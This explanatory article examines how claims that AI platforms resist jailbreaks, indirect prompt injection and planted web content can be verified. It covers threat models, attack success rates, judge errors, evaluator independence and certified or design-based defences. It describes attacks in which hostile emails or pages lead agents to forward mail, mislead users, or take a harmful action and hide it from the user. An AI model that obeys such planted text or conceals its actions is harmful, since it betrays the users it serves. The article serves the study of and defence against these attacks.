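# Claims that AI platforms resist adversarial manipulation, and whether they can be independently verified

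## What a claim of robustness says

An AI platform is the product a customer uses, made up of a model, its safeguards, and the tools and data it can access. Platforms range from chatbots to agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Vendors often tell buyers that attackers cannot easily manipulate their platforms. Some vendors sell only a guardrail product, which is a safeguard the customer adds to someone else's model, and make the same claim about it.

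A platform that claims to resist adversarial manipulation is claiming robustness, which is how far a system keeps behaving as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it misbehave. The field that studies such attempts is called adversarial machine learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out a vocabulary for it in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A buyer learns very little from the word "robust" alone, because it doesn't specify the attacker or the part of the product that has to withstand the attack.

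### The model and the finished product

Most current platforms are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Its developer trains it to refuse certain requests, and the model has no other protection on its own. Vendors then add other defences. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by where they sit: filters on what the user types, safety instructions placed before the conversation (the "system prompt"), further training of the model, interventions while the model is composing its reply, and filters on the finished reply. Only the further training stays with the model wherever it is used. The rest depend on whoever runs the model, so the same model can be well protected in one product and barely protected in another.

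Connecting a chatbot to tools and data, by contrast, gives attackers more ways to reach it. Once a vendor connects it to an email inbox, for example, anyone who knows the address can send it text, whereas before only its user could. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of these weaknesses to the fact that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so text that should be treated only as data can act as an instruction.

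A model's robustness figure may therefore overstate or understate the robustness of the product built on it. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for comparing business AI systems, draws a similar distinction when it compares systems by serving route, the path by which a model reaches the customer, rather than by model name. Testing the whole product is also harder. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who studies AI evaluation, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from model to system to several interacting agents adds sources of variance to the result.

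### Jailbreaks, injections and planted content

A jailbreak is input from a user that gets a model to break its own rules. Suppose the rules forbid swearing, and a user asks for a scene in a play with a foul-mouthed parrot. If the parrot swears, the jailbreak has worked. In Xu and colleagues' formal definition, an attacker takes a request $P$ that the model $M$ would normally refuse, applies some transformation $T$, and submits $T(P)$. The attack succeeds if a judge finds that the reply $M(T(P))$ fulfils the original request $P$. The judge compares the reply with $P$ because a model that answers a disguised request with something harmless has not failed. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most of the requests a safeguard should block. The user of a jailbreak gets what they wanted, so the harm falls on the people the output is used against and on the vendor's reputation.

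In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. Someone plants instructions in content that the system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them. For example, a recipe page might contain a line telling AI assistants to end every summary with a joke about pirates. A cook who asks for a summary and gets the joke isn't harmed, but the assistant has followed a stranger's instruction, and an assistant with access to private files or a payment system could do worse. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) lists data theft and unauthorized actions among the outcomes.

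Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between these attacks. The NIST report classes jailbreaks as "direct prompting attacks", alongside injections typed by the user. The software developer Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a January 2024 note on the report's earlier edition, called it a mistake to class jailbreaks as a kind of prompt injection. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026) also keeps them apart. It defines an injection as an attack that overrides the instructions of an application or a user, so there can be no injection where there are no such instructions. On that definition, a customer who persuades a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor has carried out an injection that breaks only the shop's rules and harms the shop. Because of this disagreement, a buyer who reads "resists prompt injection" cannot tell whether the claim covers jailbreaks.

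Planted web content can also distort an assistant's answers without containing any instruction. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs, citing a championship that does not exist. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes Germain's account that, within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI answers at the top of Google Search were all repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not. A filter that looks for hidden commands would not have caught the page, because it contained only a false statement. This kind of manipulation harms people who believe the answer and, when the subject is a product or a clinic, honest competitors ranked lower.

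### What a threat model fixes

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they can see and change, how many tries they get, and what counts as success. Vassilev and colleagues similarly classify attackers by goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals they list for attacks on generative systems are disrupting the service, making it produce wrong output, extracting private information, and getting around restrictions on its use. An attacker's knowledge of the model's inner workings ranges from complete ("white-box") to none ("black-box").

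The table uses the example of an email assistant that reads its user's inbox, writes summaries and can send messages. In the first row, the attacker is a stranger who knows nothing about the assistant, can send the user one email, and succeeds if the assistant forwards private mail. Each later row changes only one part of that case.

| Change to the threat model | What "robust" now means |
|---|---|
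| None | One hostile email from a stranger does not get private mail forwarded |
| The attacker is the user | The assistant will not write what its rules forbid, such as a batch of scam letters; forwarding the user's own mail is no longer a breach |
| The stranger can also edit a shared calendar | Text in calendar entries has no more power over the assistant than text in emails |
| The stranger can send a thousand emails | Not one of the thousand works |
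| The stranger has a copy of the assistant to practise on | The assistant withstands an email that the stranger has already refined against an identical copy |
| A misleading summary counts as success | Hostile text cannot distort what the assistant tells its user, even if no mail leaves the inbox |

A safeguard can satisfy some rows but not others. If the assistant must ask the user before it sends anything, the starting case becomes much safer, but an attacker can produce the misleading summary as easily as before. The row with the practice copy describes an adaptive attacker, who learns how the defence works and changes the attack to suit it. This is a modest assumption for any product on public sale, because the attacker can buy a subscription.

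A threat model can also give the attacker too much power. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, objects to earlier work in which the attacker could alter anything in the agent's surroundings. It limits its own attacker to places a third party could realistically reach, such as web pages and inbox messages. The objection is fair when a product fails the test, because a product that fails against an all-powerful attacker may still be safe in an ordinary office. But a defence that holds against the stronger attacker also holds against the weaker one, provided the weaker one can do nothing the stronger cannot. A vendor who tests only against the weaker attacker has to be right about which places attackers can reach.

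Robustness differs from accuracy, which is how often the answers are right, and from reliability, which is how steadily the product works in ordinary use. An assistant that misreads a date in an honest email is inaccurate, and one that handles the same email well on Monday and badly on Tuesday is unreliable. Vassilev and colleagues leave such flaws out of their subject because they can occur without an attacker. Good scores for accuracy and reliability are weak evidence of robustness, because attackers look for the inputs on which a system fails and ordinary users do not. The hot-dog answer was inaccurate, but it was also a failure of robustness because someone caused the error deliberately. An assistant that ignored every email would be immune to hostile ones but useless, so a claim of robustness also needs a figure for how much useful work the protected product still does.

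### Four forms of claim

Marketed claims take four forms, and different evidence bears on each.

The claim that a product "cannot be tricked" is absolute, so one successful attack within the stated threat model refutes it. No number of failed attacks can confirm it, because the next might work. Only a proof could, and only under the proof's assumptions. The earlier edition of the NIST report, as quoted by Willison, found "no comprehensive or foolproof solution" to adversarial prompting. A vendor may respond to a refutation by fixing only the fault that the attacker found. Gizmodo reported that Google and ChatGPT had later stopped crediting Germain with his title, but another invented story might still get through.

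A comparative claim such as "the most robust" requires testing named versions of each product against the same attacks, with the same number of tries. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives an example from July 2026. On one benchmark for indirect prompt injection, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5 within fifteen attempts, against 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for GPT 5.6 Sol. The accompanying description, "the most robust model evaluated", is carefully limited to the models on the list, that benchmark and that date. A rival with a lower rate on the same test would refute it. If a different but equally reasonable set of attacks reversed the order, the description would still be true but much less useful. Even an undisputed ranking doesn't show whether the leading model is robust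 enough for the buyer's purpose.

"No successes in 500 tests" is a numeric claim about the past. Complete records of the tests would confirm it, or refute it by showing even one success that the vendor left out. A buyer wants to know how the product will fare against the next attacker, and how well the result predicts that depends on how good the 500 attacks were. The same claim could describe 500 variations on one old trick or 500 attempts by skilled people who adapt as they go. A vendor also needs to specify what is being counted, because an attack success rate can refer to single attempts or to whole scenarios. Schneier gives the rate for Opus 5 as 0.2% for one attempt and 2% within fifteen.

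Procedural claims, such as "tested by third parties", describe what the vendor did, not what the testers found. A named tester can verify such a claim by confirming the work and its scope, or refute it by denying that the work took place. The claim is true even if the tester easily broke the product. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that outside assessments may confirm safety claims, provide methodological independence and supplement a company's expertise. Whether a particular assessment did any of this depends on its terms. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) quotes a description of evaluation as "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them" when the evaluator sees only what the developer chooses to show.

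Advertisements mix these forms. The invented sentence "independent experts attacked our assistant 500 times without success" makes a procedural claim and a numeric one, and the reader is left to infer the absolute one.

### Five questions about independence

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent when the evaluators use their own judgement on method and interpretation and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the resources for the test. The independence of a robustness test therefore depends on who paid for it, who chose the attacks, whether the product tested is the one on sale, who controls publication, and whether others can repeat the test. Independence does not guarantee rigour, and a vendor's own team with strong attacks may learn more about a product than an outsider with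 weak ones. But the public then has to trust the vendor's account of the results.

Payment matters because a tester who wants another contract has a reason to please the client. Kalkar and colleagues write that outside evaluations usually happen when a leading developer opts in to them or commissions and pays for them, and in both cases the developer controls the terms. Testers can also have a stake in the results without being paid by the vendor under test. *IBIB* is entirely the work of employees of Iterate.ai, which sells business AI systems, and it ranks eleven systems, several of them sold by competitors. The paper discloses this interest, so readers can allow for it, and adds that no vendor provided credits or discounts.

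The choice of attacks can decide the result before the test begins. In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, described the usual practice as one where "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". A vendor that knows the attacks can train against them, so results on held-out attacks, which the vendor has never seen, are stronger evidence. An outsider's participation in a test does not show that the outsider set its rules. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers built new test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. But Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing and analysis, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models. They distinguish contributing tasks to a test from setting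 its rules, including what counts as harm and how to score it.

Testers often examine something other than the product on sale. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reported that when the two companies tested each other's models in 2025, both relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models because these would have interfered with the tests. This is a sensible way to study how a model behaves by itself, but the results are a poor guide to what customers would have encountered. Test results can also stop matching the product as it changes over time. Kalkar and colleagues would confine every finding to the version, components and setting tested, and require a fresh review when the vendor updates the model or changes the technology around it.

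If a vendor can block unfavourable reports, a favourable one loses much of its value, because readers cannot know how many others were blocked. Two people familiar with talks about placing outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Reuters that, as late as October 5, 2026, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what the evaluators could publish. The companies gave a different account in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own conclusions and what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over the full text, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential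 information without the company's consent, so what the evaluator can publish depends heavily on who decides what is confidential.

Independent repetition is the strongest check on a published result and the hardest to arrange, because it requires access to the same version of the product, the same attacks and the same scoring rules. *IBIB* concedes that readers cannot refute results from its private test set. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, in a piece summarised by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), argues for openness about a test's purpose and method but would withhold details of jailbreaks, to prevent misuse and to keep the test material from contaminating later results. For confidential material more generally, Kalkar and colleagues propose confidentiality agreements and controlled-access environments for evaluators, along with a public statement of each evaluation's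 scope, overall result and limitations. Readers of such a statement still could not rerun the test, but they could check whether it covered the product and the attacker that the advertisement referred to.

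## How attack success is measured, and what a low rate shows

Counting an attack success rate by attempt or by scenario can give answers seventy times apart for the same product.

### Attempts and scenarios

Testers usually build a test from scenarios, each of which specifies a task for the AI system, a place where the attacker can put text, and a harmful outcome that counts as success. In one scenario, an assistant checks its user's inbox, the attacker writes one of the emails, and the attack succeeds if the assistant marks an urgent message as read. The per-attempt success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and the per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The per-scenario rate rises with the number of attempts allowed, so it means little unless the tester states that number.

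Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, give success rates per attempt and per scenario for a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The rate per attempt is the better guide to how often a stray attack gets through, and Claude Opus 4.5, made by Anthropic, had the lowest, at 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts. Attackers still broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), which is a better guide to whether a persistent attacker can find a way in.

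The rate per attempt also depends on how good the attempts are. The contest's figure includes beginners' failures and first drafts. When the organisers, from the security firm Gray Swan, reran 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model, the rate for Opus 4.5 was 2.5%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a rate of 4.7% on an older Gray Swan benchmark, also made of selected attacks. The highest of these three rates for the same model is nine times the lowest.

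### Repeated attempts

Suppose that every attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and that no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and $k$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success within $k$ attempts is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

At $p = 1\%$, this gives 9.6% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred.

Anthropic publishes rates of this kind in its system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's tests and risks. The rates come from Gray Swan's newer benchmark for indirect prompt injection. The table compares these rates and the older figures for Opus 4.5 with the formula.

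| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

Every published figure is lower than the value the formula gives. Rounding explains only part of the gap for Opus 5. A rate printed as 0.2% could be as low as 0.15%, but the formula then gives 2.2%, which is still above the published figure.

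The likely explanation is that scenarios differ in difficulty. For example, a test might have ten scenarios, nine of them impossible to break and one in which each attempt has a 20% chance of success. The average success rate per attempt is then 2%, for which the formula gives a 26% success rate within fifteen attempts. The true rate is just under 10%, because the attacker almost always breaks the weak scenario and never breaks the others, and further attempts cannot raise it above 10%. More generally, if scenario $i$ has success rate $p_i$ per attempt, the success rate within $k$ attempts is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^k$ over all scenarios. That expression flattens out as $p_i$ rises, so when the rates differ, its average is lower than the formula's result for the average $p$.

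A simple pattern of this kind fits the figures for Opus 4.5. If 37% of scenarios were immune and each attempt at the rest had about a 7.5% chance of success, the rates would be 4.7% for one attempt, 34% within ten and 63% within a hundred. Those two assumptions can be chosen to match the first and last rates, so only the ten-attempt rate tests the pattern. Other patterns could fit too.

Tests that publish results for each scenario show large differences between scenarios. In a benchmark described in *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a baseline attacker played 50 rounds against one model in each of 21 scenarios. It won more than 70% of the rounds in seven scenarios and fewer than 20% in nine, including three in which it won none.

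The Opus 5 card reports a starker case, in which Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts at each scenario against the model with extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts in coding scenarios and 0.54% in scenarios where the model operates a computer through its screen. From either rate, the formula predicts that Shade would succeed at least once in about two thirds of scenarios. It did so in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios and only 1 of the 14 computer-use scenarios. All of the roughly fifteen successes in 2,800 computer-use attempts came in that one scenario, so the success rate there was about 7.5%. That rate is more relevant to a customer whose work resembles that scenario.

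The meaning of "within 15 attempts" also depends on what counts as an attempt. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attempts come from a fixed set of 1,130 attacks that had transferred well between models, so the attacker does not learn from a failure and revise. Anthropic defines the published figure as the probability that an attacker finds a successful attack after $k$ attempts, but its description of the benchmark does not specify whether the fifteen are different attacks on one scenario or repeated runs of one attack. If they are repeated runs, differences between attacks would flatten the curve, as would differences between scenarios. In either case, the 2.0% is for an attacker using ready-made attacks, who is a weaker opponent than the adaptive attacker in a threat model.

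Unequal rates also make it harder to predict what a larger number of attempts would do. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the success rates of different harmful requests with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its two parameters are $\alpha$ and $\beta$. When the number of attempts $N$ is large, the success rate is then approximately

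$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The share of requests that still hold out shrinks as a power of $N$, far more slowly than the exponential decline in the simple formula. From 100 attempts per request, this method predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler baseline. The fitted parameters belong to one combination of requests, attack, model and judge, so they don't carry over to a different product.

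Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of jailbreak methods can reverse as the number of attempts increases. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another after one attempt but better after fifteen. Product rankings could reverse in the same way, so a comparison based on single attempts could mislead a buyer.

How many attempts a real attacker gets is debatable. Anthropic calls its tests with Shade deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. That is reasonable for someone sending a thousand emails to one company, but it applies less to a hostile web page, because every assistant that reads the page gives the attacker another attempt without extra effort.

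### When no attack succeeds

A test with zero successes still puts a limit on the true rate. If that rate is $p$, then $n$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the bound is about $3/n$. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of tests of $n$ attempts would have produced at least one success.

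If a hypothetical test makes 300 attempts to attack an assistant by email and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, the upper bound at 95% confidence. At that rate, a company whose assistant reads 10,000 hostile emails of the same kind in a year would suffer about 100 successful attacks.

Even a 1% bound is too low if the 300 attempts were ten repeats of 30 scenarios. A model that resists an attack once will often resist it again for the same reason, so the repeats are not independent. If all ten repeats always agree, the test has only 30 independent results and the bound is about 10%. The right bound lies between 1% and 10%, depending on how closely the repeats agree. More repeats would improve the estimate for those 30 scenarios but would not show how the model handles others, so 300 different scenarios are much better evidence.

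In Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5, the bound also depends on whether attempts or scenarios are counted. Attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, and none succeeded when the product ran in auto mode, which screens incoming content and blocks dangerous actions. If the 1,290 attempts are treated as independent, the upper bound on the success rate per attempt is 0.23%. Counting the 129 scenarios instead gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the share of similar scenarios that an attacker with ten attempts could break. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, went further than either bound supports. Schneier was more cautious when writing about the model's results on the Gray Swan benchmark. He said blocking has improved a great deal in specific cases, but he considers prevention impossible in the general case.

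All these bounds assume that future attacks resemble the sampled ones. That assumption may fail because attackers deliberately search for weaknesses. If one phrasing in a million defeats a product, a test of 300 ordinary phrasings will almost certainly miss it, but a skilled attacker may still find it.

Anthropic had earlier reported that Shade never succeeded against Opus 4.5 in computer-use scenarios, even with 200 attempts, when the model's extended reasoning was on. It wrote in that model's card that the result had exhausted the benchmark and that the company would develop stronger attacks. In the computer-use results published with Opus 5, Shade succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 in 7 of 14 scenarios, also with reasoning on and without extra safeguards. Stronger attacks may not be the whole reason, because the models differ, but the results show that the earlier zero was not a lasting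 property of Claude models.

An attacker with a working attack can also reuse it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The 0.5% average therefore doesn't describe the chance of success for someone who already has a working attack.

### Deciding what counts as success

Testers need a way to judge whether each attempt worked. If the harm is an action, such as sending a file to a stranger, a program can check whether it happened. Anthropic used this kind of program in its browser test of Opus 5. If the harm is in what a model writes, testers usually use another AI model, or a classifier trained for the purpose, to judge the text.

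These automated judges make many mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) measured their precision, the share of flagged replies that are real successes, and their recall, the share of real successes that they flag. A dedicated classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models used as judges had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. The weakest would find only about 6 of every 100 real successes, so a vendor could report a low rate because its judge misses most successful attacks. The researchers also attacked the classifier, using access to its inner workings, and got it to reverse 21 of 30 correct and confident findings of harm.

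Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the relation between the true rate $\alpha$ and the rate a tester should expect to report:

$$\text{expected rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of successful attacks that the judge correctly counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. When attacks rarely succeed, the reported success rate depends mostly on the FPR. Suppose the true success rate is 0.2%, and the judge catches 90% of real successes but wrongly flags 1% of failures. The reported rate would be about 1.2%, and most of the attacks counted as successes would actually have failed.

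When a single success is enough to count a scenario as broken, the judge's false positives accumulate. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts, there is a 63% chance that it will flag at least one of 100 attempts even if they all fail. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines this effect for attacks that sample many replies. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for the judge's precision. False positives make a product look worse than it is, so a vendor that reports a low rate despite them has a stronger case. Anthropic made this argument about its Opus 4.5 browser test, describing the AI grader as prone to false positives but almost certain to catch real successes.

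The definition of success can change a rate even when the judge makes no errors. In most scenarios of the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, an attack had to cause the harmful action and also leave no sign of it in the assistant's final reply. A program checked the action, and an AI judge scored the reply from 0 to 10. The organisers chose the pass mark from experience and did not tune it on the data. For Opus 4.5, fewer than a quarter of the attacks that passed the action check also passed the AI judge. Its 0.5% attack success rate is therefore a rate of concealed harm, and the model took the harmful action more often. Attempts also counted as failures unless the participant submitted them for judging.

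### Safety and usefulness

A system that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so a low rate should be reported alongside the share of legitimate requests the system completes. Anthropic reports both for its coding agent, Claude Code, in a test with 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate ones on sensitive subjects such as testing a website for weaknesses. The requests are not disguised as they would be in a jailbreak, but the results show the trade-off. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more of the malicious requests than Opus 5 (92.4% against 89.0%) but completed fewer of the legitimate ones (91.6% against 99.8%). A security team might reasonably prefer Opus 5, because Sonnet 5 would turn away about one legitimate request in twelve.

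Safeguards that screen content have a similar drawback, and it grows when attacks are rare. If a filter catches every hostile email but wrongly blocks 1% of honest ones, and one email in 10,000 is hostile, it blocks about a hundred honest emails for each attack it stops. Staff who see so many false alarms may start to approve blocked messages without reading them, or switch the filter off. Anthropic's table for the browser test gives the success rate of attacks with and without auto mode, but not the share of ordinary tasks that auto mode interrupts, so the zero in that table doesn't show how much the protection disrupts ordinary work.

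### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, say attack success rates can be compared only if they measure quantities that are meaningful to compare and measure them accurately. They liken breaking the first condition to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one in a medical trial.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2, an older model from Meta. One method succeeded on 89% of requests and the other on 31%, but the first sampled 392 replies to each request and kept the most promising, while the second sampled one. A request that produces a harmful reply 1% of the time has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 tries, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better. In a separate experiment, they sent Llama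 2 harmful requests without a jailbreak and sampled 50 replies to each. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of requests, close to the 88% that an earlier study had reported for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, though the two studies used different judges to score the replies.

The test requests can also be flawed. The same earlier study reported success rates above 80% for requests about political activities that OpenAI's rules supposedly banned. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten such requests and found that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering seven might, and answering the other two would not. A model that answered those two was behaving properly, but the earlier study counted its answers as successful attacks.

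A judge can bias a comparison between two systems even if its overall accuracy is the same on both. Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each system, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. On the first system, it catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 30% of failed ones as successes. On the second, it catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones. The reported success rates are then 60% and 46%, so two equally vulnerable systems appear to differ by 14 points. Judges' errors have also differed between systems in practice, as in one study where judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend that testers publish the judge's accuracy separately for each system tested.

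The Gray Swan ranking that Opus 5 leads meets several of these conditions, since every model faced the same attacks with the same number of tries. But Anthropic's models ran without extra safeguards, while rival models ran as their vendors offer them to the public, with whatever protection that includes. If anything, this favours the rivals. Gemini 3.1 Pro is on the chart, but Anthropic warns against comparing it directly because participants had developed some of the attacks against that model. Opus 5's lead also varies with the number of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate is about fifteen times Opus 5's at one attempt and ten times within fifteen attempts.

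Small gaps in such a ranking may be noise. If Gray Swan ran each of the 1,130 attacks once, a rate of 0.2% would mean about two successes, and one more or fewer could decide whether Opus 5 ranked ahead of Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. Mythos 5's rate within fifteen attempts was 2.6%. Counting scenarios instead of attempts can also reverse a ranking. In the coding scenarios, with reasoning on and a filter for injected instructions, Shade succeeded in 0.09% of attempts against Sonnet 5 and 0.18% against Opus 5, but it broke five scenarios on Sonnet 5 and four on Opus 5.

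Comparisons across time need the same care, because vendors revise their tests. Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 reports that Opus 4.8 refused 95.2% of the malicious Claude Code requests and succeeded on 94.8% of the legitimate ones. The later card for Opus 5 reports 89.4% and 99.8% for the same model, and Anthropic attributes such changes to updates in the evaluation. On the updated test, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differ by less than half a point in how often they refuse malicious requests. Comparing the old figure for Opus 4.8 with the new figure for Opus 5 would make it look as if refusals had fallen by six points.

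## What can be proved about robustness

Unlike a test, a proof of robustness covers every attack within its assumptions, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Researchers have proved some systems robust, but only against attackers with narrowly defined powers.

### Certificates for image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that gives each picture a label, such as "cat". An attacker can often make it give the wrong label by making changes to the picture that are too small for people to notice. Many proposed defences seemed to work until someone tried a stronger attack, so some researchers turned to certified robustness, a guarantee that no change below a stated size can alter the label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) improved the guarantee for one such method and applied it to ImageNet, a large collection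 of labelled photographs.

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$. To label a picture, $g$ adds random noise, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, to each of many copies of the picture. It then runs $f$ on every copy and returns the most common label. If an attacker alters the picture slightly, the distribution of noisy copies shifts only slightly and still mostly overlaps the old one, so a label that was winning by a wide margin still wins.

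Suppose that $f$ gives the leading label to a noisy copy with probability at least $p_A$, and any other label with probability at most $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$'s answer stays the same for every change smaller than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p$. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the two values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are 2.326 and −2.326, so $R = 0.25 \times 4.652 = 1.16$.

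The proof is easiest to follow with two labels, where $p_B = 1-p_A$ and the formula becomes $R=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Among classifiers that give the leading label with probability $p_A$, the one most vulnerable to a given change has a flat boundary perpendicular to that change, at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from the picture. A change smaller than this distance leaves more than half of the noisy copies on the original side, so the label survives even in this worst case. A larger change can alter that classifier's label, so nobody can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

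A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel by 255 levels, the full range, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each. A sticker that changed a hundred pixels by 100 levels each would make a change of size 3.9, far outside the certificate in the example.

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large classifier, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies of each picture to guess the leading label and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. They certified the correct label for 49% of test pictures at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1.0 and 12% at radius 3.0. Larger radii require more noise, which also makes the classifier less accurate on unaltered pictures. Its accuracy on them was 67% at the noise level best for radius 0.5 and 44% at the level best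 for radius 3.0. An attacker can also use a change inside the certified radius to make the vote so close that the program declines to answer.

*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later research that tried other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes, and research that found limits to the method. The method suits outside verification because the theorem assumes nothing about how $f$ works. Anyone who can run $f$ on noisy pictures can repeat the certification without seeing the inner workings of $f$.

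### Why text is harder to certify

Distance is a useful measure for pictures because a change too small to see should not change the label. Text has no generally accepted equivalent. Deleting "not" from "do not pay this invoice" reverses the meaning, even though it removes only three letters. Translating the sentence into French changes almost every letter but keeps the meaning.

A developer could still choose a measure, such as the number of words changed, and try to certify a model against changes of up to three words. That might help against someone who tampers with an existing document. But someone writing a hostile email chooses every word, so there is no original to compare it with. The correct response also depends on who is speaking. The model should treat "Forward this to accounts" as an instruction when it comes from the user, but only as something to report when it appears in a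 stranger's email.

### Guarantees from the design

A developer can limit what a model can cause when it reacts to a text, instead of proving how it reacts to every possible text. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a formal language for building agents, describes the most principled defences as ones that classify data by its source and do not rely on inspecting its content. These defences combine two techniques. The dual-LLM pattern divides the work between a model that plans and a model that reads untrusted text. Information-flow control labels every piece of data with how far to trust it, and passes the label on to anything computed from that data.

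Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the date of a meeting in Maria's email and add it to the calendar. The planning model receives only this request and writes a short program: open the email, extract the date, create the entry. A separate model with no access to tools reads the email and returns "14 May", which is labeled "untrusted". If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, the reading model may try to follow it, but the program has no forwarding step, so the attack can at most put false information in the date field.

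Agents that keep notes or files between requests need further protection, since hostile text saved during one request could affect the plan for a later one. *SPA* (2026) proposes that the planner write a complete program before any tool runs, so that a checker can determine in advance which data will affect which action. Saved results keep their labels, and the planner can use them in later programs without reading their contents.

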